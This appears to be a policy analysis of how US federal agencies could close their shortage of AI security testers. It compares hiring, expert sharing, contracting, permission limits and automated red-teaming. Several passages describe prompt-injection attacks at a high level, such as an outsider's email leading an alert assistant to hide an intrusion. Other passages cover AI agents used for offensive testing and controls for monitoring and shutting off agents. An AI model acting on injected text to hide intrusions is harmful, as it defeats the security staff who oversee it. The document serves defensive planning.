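Some security officials think the attention to AI is misplaced. At a conference in September 2026, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's Cyber Division said that the same measures that would have stopped yesterday's attacks will stop those of the next 18 months (Geller, 2026, *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*). He and others meant routine work such as securing logins and monitoring the edge of the network. On this view, an agency has its priorities wrong if it spends three weeks testing attacks on its chatbot while its servers go unpatched.

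The incidents so far mostly support him. The CISA uploads were a data-handling mistake. OpenAI's agents retrieved Census Bureau data with login credentials they found online, according to DT Next. An exposed password is a weakness whether a person or an AI finds it. Even FDD, which wants much more work on securing agents, illustrates what Chinese hackers can do with an ordinary case, in which a backdoor in widely used business software went unnoticed for a long time.

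The best reply is that AI systems inherit these weaknesses and extend them. Bilnoski's point holds for the inherited weaknesses, since better logins protect the alert assistant too. But the assistant also gives outsiders a new way to influence the agency's actions. A stranger's email could already mislead the person who read it, but with the assistant installed, it may also affect which alerts the whole security team sees.

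EchoLeak is the clearest example of an attack the basics don't stop. It needed no password, malware or click, so stronger logins and more careful employees wouldn't have prevented it. Some of the basics also work less well with AI agents. FDD points out that NIST's controls assume an agency can trace each action to a user, which becomes difficult when one agent starts others and they act on each other's instructions.

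Past damage is also a limited guide to future risk, because most agencies that use AI agents were still piloting them in 2026. A small record of harm may partly reflect how little these agents can do so far, and the harm could grow as agencies give them more permissions.

The two sides disagree more about what to work on first than about what to protect, and the right order depends on the system. Testing a low-risk chatbot can wait while the agency fixes its logins, but testing the alert assistant shouldn't wait long. If the testers are busy, the agency can revoke the assistant's permission to close alerts until someone has time to test it with simulated attacks.

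## What would narrow the gap, and what evidence supports it?

Removing permissions from AI systems would probably reduce the danger fastest. An administrator can do it in minutes, and the limit holds even if nobody in the agency knows how to attack a model. This reduces the expertise an agency needs but doesn't add any. To gain expertise, the agency can hire and train testers, share experts with other agencies, or pay outsiders to test its systems. Nobody seems to have compared these strategies in a federal agency, so the costs and times below are rough estimates.

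| Strategy | How it would help | Cost | Time to effect | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build skills inside agencies | Staff who know the agency's systems can attack them after every change | About $1 million a year in pay for seven testers | One to three years | Plenty of applicants, few measured results | Specialists are hard to hire and keep |
| Share scarce experts | One team or reserve serves many agencies | Pay, clearances and an office to run it | A year or more to set up | Mostly interviews, plus one failed program | Employers don't want to release their experts |
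| Buy assurance | Outside testers attack the system and report | Contract fees | Months | Outsiders have found serious flaws | A buyer without skill can't judge the report |
| Need less expertise | A successful attack can do less harm | Analysts' time | Days or weeks | Strong in principle, no federal trial | The AI saves less work |

GAO's November 2026 assessment addresses much of this in 16 policy options, which GAO presents as alternatives to choose from. Seven are about governing AI tools, four about guidance and basic practices, three about research and two about the workforce. Because they concern AI for cybersecurity, they are more relevant to the hypothetical alert assistant than to a benefits chatbot.

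### Hiring and training testers

GAO's two workforce options are to strengthen cyber staff's AI expertise and to maintain their skills in current cybersecurity practices. Agencies need both, although both take time from the same training hours. An analyst who has investigated many intrusions by hand is more likely to notice when an AI assistant's summary of one is wrong.

Unlike outsiders, in-house testers already know what the assistant connects to and can attack it again on the day the vendor updates the model. A large agency would need roughly seven of them if it concentrated on its riskiest systems. At the average pay agencies reported for cyber staff, seven would cost about $1 million a year, though AI security specialists would cost more.

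The government's main hiring effort is Tech Force, an OPM program that recruits early-career technologists for two-year posts. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the program had about 500 engineers in November 2026, roughly half its initial goal. Kupor, OPM's director, said the program "is going really well." But the Treasury Department alone has lost nearly 2,200 IT management employees since January 2025, more than four times the number Tech Force has hired for the whole government. A Treasury official quoted in FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* said the department had relied very heavily on Tech Force.

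OPM is expanding this approach. The Pentagon now has its own branch of Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). In August, OPM set a government-wide goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33 percent of external hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). None of these figures shows how many recruits can attack an AI system.

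Two-year posts are also a poor fit for a skill that takes a long time to learn. If a recruit needs a year to become a competent tester, the agency gets one year of useful work before she leaves. To have seven competent testers at any time, it would have to employ 14. Experienced mentors could shorten the learning period, but the agency would have to keep those mentors longer than two years.

A lack of interest in government work doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, said about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in such work through her organization, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first cohort and 3,000 for a later one. Anastasoff judges an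 agency by whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months. However, expressing interest takes little effort, and many of these people probably have no experience in AI security.

Creating a post doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill it. The Pentagon's responsible AI office at one point had seven of its 10 positions vacant. Congress may provide more money. A Democratic staff director on the House Homeland Security Committee said the incoming majority would try to reverse cuts to agencies and speed up cyber hiring, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. This is only a stated intention, and Democrats won't control the White House.

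Agencies know little about which hiring and training efforts work, and this is the weakest part of the case for them. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) examined five departments, some of which had tried to fix problems such as recruiting difficulties and inadequate funding. None had evaluated whether its fixes worked. ExecutiveGov reports that in a wider review of 23 agencies, nine had evaluated some aspects of their workforce programs, and five had used the results to expand some of them. An agency that wants to copy a successful program for AI testers therefore has few to choose from.

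### Why the cyber rotation program failed

Congress created the Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program in 2022 so that cyber staff could work at another agency for six to 12 months, then bring what they learned back to their own. In principle, an employee from a small agency could have spent a year with an experienced red team.

GAO reported in July 2026 that 634 employees applied for at least 106 positions at 13 participating agencies, and that eight completed assignments. GAO also says in the same summary that eight were approved, so fewer may have finished.

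The program failed even though about six people applied for every position. OPM's own review in October 2024 found that too few applicants were eligible, partly because some were contractors, and that managers at applicants' home agencies didn't support the program. A manager who approved a rotation lost an employee to another agency for up to a year, and her own agency would benefit only if the employee came back and stayed.

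OPM's review suggested advertising positions with lower qualification thresholds and encouraging agency leaders to approve rotations. OPM did neither. It advertised no positions in 2025, planned none for 2026, and has effectively suspended the rotation program, which expires in June 2027. GAO made no recommendations because the program had already stopped.

The rotation program covered cyber work in general, so it provides little evidence on whether a rotation teaches AI testing. But it shows that sharing experts depends on their managers agreeing to release them. Managers might approve a two-week assignment to attack one system more readily than a year away, especially if the receiving agency paid for the expert's time.

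### A central testing service

A permanent central team would not require managers to lend staff. Agencies would submit their AI systems, and the team would attack the riskiest ones. It could also build a shared library of attacks. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so an attack written for one agency's assistant could reveal the same weakness at other agencies.

The team would have to choose carefully which systems to test. Twenty testers working 220 days a year could complete about 147 assessments if each took 30 tester-days, enough to test 73 systems twice. The IRS and the Pentagon alone have about 500 AI use cases. Each agency would still need someone who could explain what its assistant reads and what it can do, and its own authorizing official would have to accept the remaining risk.

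CISA is an obvious place for such a team because it already helps civilian agencies defend their networks, but it is short of staff. The BRIDGE AI Act, one of four bills that House Republicans introduced in November 2026, would create a CISA pilot to bring in specialists from national laboratories, research centers, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, but members could reintroduce it.

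### A reserve of outside specialists

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) proposes a National AI Reserve Corps in its report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Most people with AI security expertise work outside government, and LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of them on staff at competitive salaries would be too expensive. The corps would let the government call on them for short periods instead.

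Suppose a university researcher joined the reserve. A program office would check her skills and sponsor her security clearance in advance, while she stayed in her university job. She would practice with other reservists and federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. Once called up, she would become a "special government employee," a status that allows up to 130 days of service a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. The government might pay her on the federal scale, and her university could make up the difference from her usual salary where the law allowed.

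Clearing people in advance is the most convincing part of the plan. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. A first-time Top Secret clearance costs an agency over $5,000. Some agencies reject applicants for past drug use that others would overlook, and an agency may take weeks or months to accept another agency's clearance. Only US citizens can get clearances, which excludes many of the country's AI experts.

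Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. An engineer at an AI company often holds shares or stock options in it. If she tested an alert assistant built on her employer's model, she would have a financial reason to find few weaknesses. With a competitor's model, she would have a reason to find many, and she would learn how to attack a rival's product. Few people would sell their shares to do a few weeks of government work. LawAI suggests keeping such reservists away from certain information and decisions, and granting waivers case by case. For testing, the simplest rule would be to assign her only to systems in which neither her employer nor its competitors had a stake. But a handful of companies make most of the leading models, so that rule might leave few systems for her to test.

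LawAI considers four possible hosts for the corps. NIST understands the technology but has little experience with emergencies. DHS has that experience, but several researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI they would be less likely to join a program sponsored by DHS. The Department of Energy has long worked with outside scientists, though emergency response isn't its main job. The White House would attract recruits who value prestige, but a new president could easily drop the program.

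The corps is meant for crises that last days or weeks, not for routine testing. A large agency that concentrated on its riskiest systems would need about 1,500 person-days of testing a year. If each reservist gave 20 days, that agency alone would need about 76 of them. Employers might also refuse to release reservists during a crisis, when they would need the same experts themselves. The rotation program supports this concern, since managers wouldn't lend staff even to other parts of the same government.

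### Paying outsiders to test

Outside testers can find flaws that insiders missed. An outside company discovered EchoLeak, and British government red teamers helped CAISI write attacks that succeeded far more often than the published ones. But an agency without AI expertise may not be able to choose a good tester or judge the quality of the work.

LawAI suggests putting experts on retainer, so that they have clearances and building access before the agency needs them but bill only for the hours they work. FEMA already signs some contracts before disasters happen. An agency could also sign a general contract with several companies and let them compete for each job. Either arrangement takes months to set up, but the agency could then order a test quickly. Contractors' staff are mostly exempt from the personal conflict-of-interest rules that complicate the reserve, but the companies can still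 have conflicts. For example, a company that helped an agency choose its assistant has a reason to avoid concluding that the choice was bad.

Suppose two vendors bid to supply the alert assistant, and each includes a report from an independent assessor. The first assessor found an attack success rate of 0.4 percent, and the second found 2 percent. The first tried published attacks, once each, on an assistant that could only write summaries. The second spent two weeks revising its attacks and targeted an assistant that could close alerts. An official who compares only the percentages will choose the vendor with the weaker evidence, even though both assessors reported their results honestly.

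GAO found that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI, which makes this more likely because assessors have no common test to run. LawAI warns that contracting staff may lack the background or time to judge such work. It adds that some crisis work could count as a critical function, for which federal rules require an agency to keep enough in-house expertise to manage its contractors. Clement argues more broadly in Nextgov/FCW that the government can't buy its way out of the skills gap.

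An agency can't buy all the skill it needs, but it may need only a little of its own. One employee who has attacked language models could tell from the two reports why the percentages aren't comparable. She could also repeat 20 of the assessor's attacks on the agency's own copy, then try a few new ones. If one of hers works on the first afternoon, the agency should ask for a refund. The agency should also choose and pay the assessor itself, because an assessor who depends on vendors for work has a reason to be lenient with them.

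### Designs that need less expertise

An agency that can't measure how often an attack succeeds can still limit what the attack achieves, provided an administrator sets the permissions correctly.

Tony Brannum, the Agriculture Department's chief information security officer, said agencies can no longer give AI agents unlimited access, according to MeriTalk's *DOT, USDA See Opportunity in New AI Cyber Reality*. The AI INSIGHT Act, another of the November bills, is meant to let civilian agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, restrict each to what its job requires, monitor it and shut it off. Most of these controls are ordinary administration. Guidance that the US and four allies issued in May 2026 also recommends introducing agents in stages and maintaining human oversight.

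Three of GAO's options go further:

- Require a person to authorize consequential actions that an AI tool initiates.
- Keep a fallback for critical security functions, such as fixed rules or manual procedures, in case the AI fails or becomes unavailable.
- Keep autonomous AI, and AI whose answers vary, out of consequential functions until someone certifies it.

Human approval suits rare actions such as account lockouts, but the approver needs to see the original login record as well as the AI assistant's summary, because an attacker who can influence the summary can influence the decision.

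Closing alerts is harder because there are so many. In the earlier example, the assistant closed 3,280 alerts a day, and an analyst needed one minute to review each. Suppose that about 1,000 of those alerts contain no text from outsiders, and that fixed rules using only records outsiders can't write could close another 1,200, such as those set off by the agency's own scheduled scans.

| Who closes alerts | Extra work for analysts each day | What an attacker could still do |
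|---|---|---|
| The assistant closes all 3,280 | None | Get the assistant to hide an intrusion |
| The assistant closes the 1,000 without outsiders' text | 38 hours | Mislead an analyst through a summary |
| The assistant closes those 1,000, and fixed rules close 1,200 more | 18 hours | Mislead an analyst, or imitate an alert that the rules close |
| Analysts close everything | 55 hours | Mislead an analyst through a summary |

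The third arrangement keeps about two-thirds of the time saved, and the agency gives up 18 hours a day, or the work of two or three analysts. An assessor can read the rules line by line and confirm that they give the same answer every time. More of the saving now comes from the rules than from the assistant, which accounts for about 17 hours a day. GAO also suggests evaluating whether AI security tools provide enough value, and an agency that did so might decide this assistant wasn't worth its price.

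A fallback works only if someone notices that it is needed. GAO's definition covers cases in which an AI system produces results inconsistent with its intended use, but a single wrongly closed alert is harder to notice than an outage. If the fallback is manual, analysts also have to remember how to sort alerts without the AI assistant, which is a good reason for GAO's option on sustaining current skills. An agency could have them practice by switching the assistant off for a day every few months.

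Certification would be the strictest of the three, but until there are accepted criteria for what a system must pass, the rule could become either an indefinite ban or a formality. A ban would also put agencies at a disadvantage, since attackers are using AI to move faster. Some agencies may also lack the staff to authorize every action. Jennifer Franks, who oversees cybersecurity work at GAO, agreed at an October event that agencies may not always have a person in the loop, according to FedScoop.

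### Could AI do the testing?

Attackers have already automated much of this kind of work. In June 2026, investigators found that someone had built a laboratory where several AI agents tested malicious code against security products. GAO says the agents looked for new techniques in published research, matched them to known attack frameworks, tried them in test environments and reported the results. A defender's automated red team would do almost the same things.

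The technology is strong enough to be useful. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help, and the Agriculture Department has begun piloting them, according to MeriTalk. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, AI attackers also hijacked language models, which is a different task from finding software flaws.

If automating the attacks cut each assessment from 15 days of a tester's time to five, an agency with 129 systems would need six testers instead of 18. Testers would spend those five days deciding which harms matter, setting up a safe copy of the system and checking the results.

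The tester can confirm a successful attack by running it again, but a report of "no weaknesses found" may only mean the tool missed them.

A tester can judge the tool by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the assistant. Suppose she plants ten, and the tool finds eight of them plus four that nobody knew about. If the real weaknesses are as easy to find as the planted ones, the tool finds about 80 percent of them, so there were about 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 real weaknesses and about one has not been found. That assumption is generous to the tool, because the tester can plant only the kinds of weakness she already knows, and the tool may be worse at finding others.

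Asking an AI to check its own work doesn't reliably help, as Tsegai and colleagues found with agents that investigated alerts. Automated attackers can also do damage. In 2026, misconfigured tests reached real organizations, so anyone running an automated attacker needs to know how to keep it inside the test environment.

Price may also affect the gap. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory discounts expire, according to ExecutiveGov. Many services charge by the amount of text a model processes, so running thousands of test attacks after each update could become expensive. But if agencies also deploy new systems more slowly, their testers will have fewer systems to catch up on.

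For now, automation looks most useful to agencies that already have a competent tester, who can use it to run far more attacks and knows when to distrust a clean result. An agency with no tester could still use it to find obvious weaknesses, as long as nobody treats a clean result as approval.

### How to tell whether the gap is narrowing

The most useful single measure would be the share of deployed AI systems whose current versions qualified staff have tested by attacking them. Testers should qualify by finding most of the weaknesses planted in a practice system, not by holding a certificate.

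This share is accurate only if the inventory is complete. An agency that has tested 40 of its 129 listed systems can report 31 percent, but if the list omits 30 untested systems, the true figure is 25 percent. ExecutiveGov reports that Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, still recommends complete inventories, as GAO did in 2023. LawAI wants agencies to keep a similar inventory of their staff's AI security skills and clearances and report it to OPM.

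An agency could also raise its share by testing 40 harmless chatbots first. It should therefore report the figure separately for systems that can take consequential actions, along with a few others that are harder to improve without doing the work:

- The number of days between a vendor's model update and the next attack test.
- The share of AI agents whose permissions someone has reviewed in the past year, and how many permissions the reviewers removed.
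- The share of planted weaknesses that the agency's testers, contractors and automated tools each find.
- The share of serious weaknesses that the agency fixes, or contains by removing a permission, within 30 days.

Counts of applicants, recruits and completed courses are easier to collect but can badly mislead, as the rotation program's 634 applications would have done. None of these measures would show whether better testing prevents real harm. The ROOT CAUSE Act, also among the November bills, would help show this by creating a board at CISA to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. If attackers had got in through an AI system, the board could check whether and how anyone had tested it.
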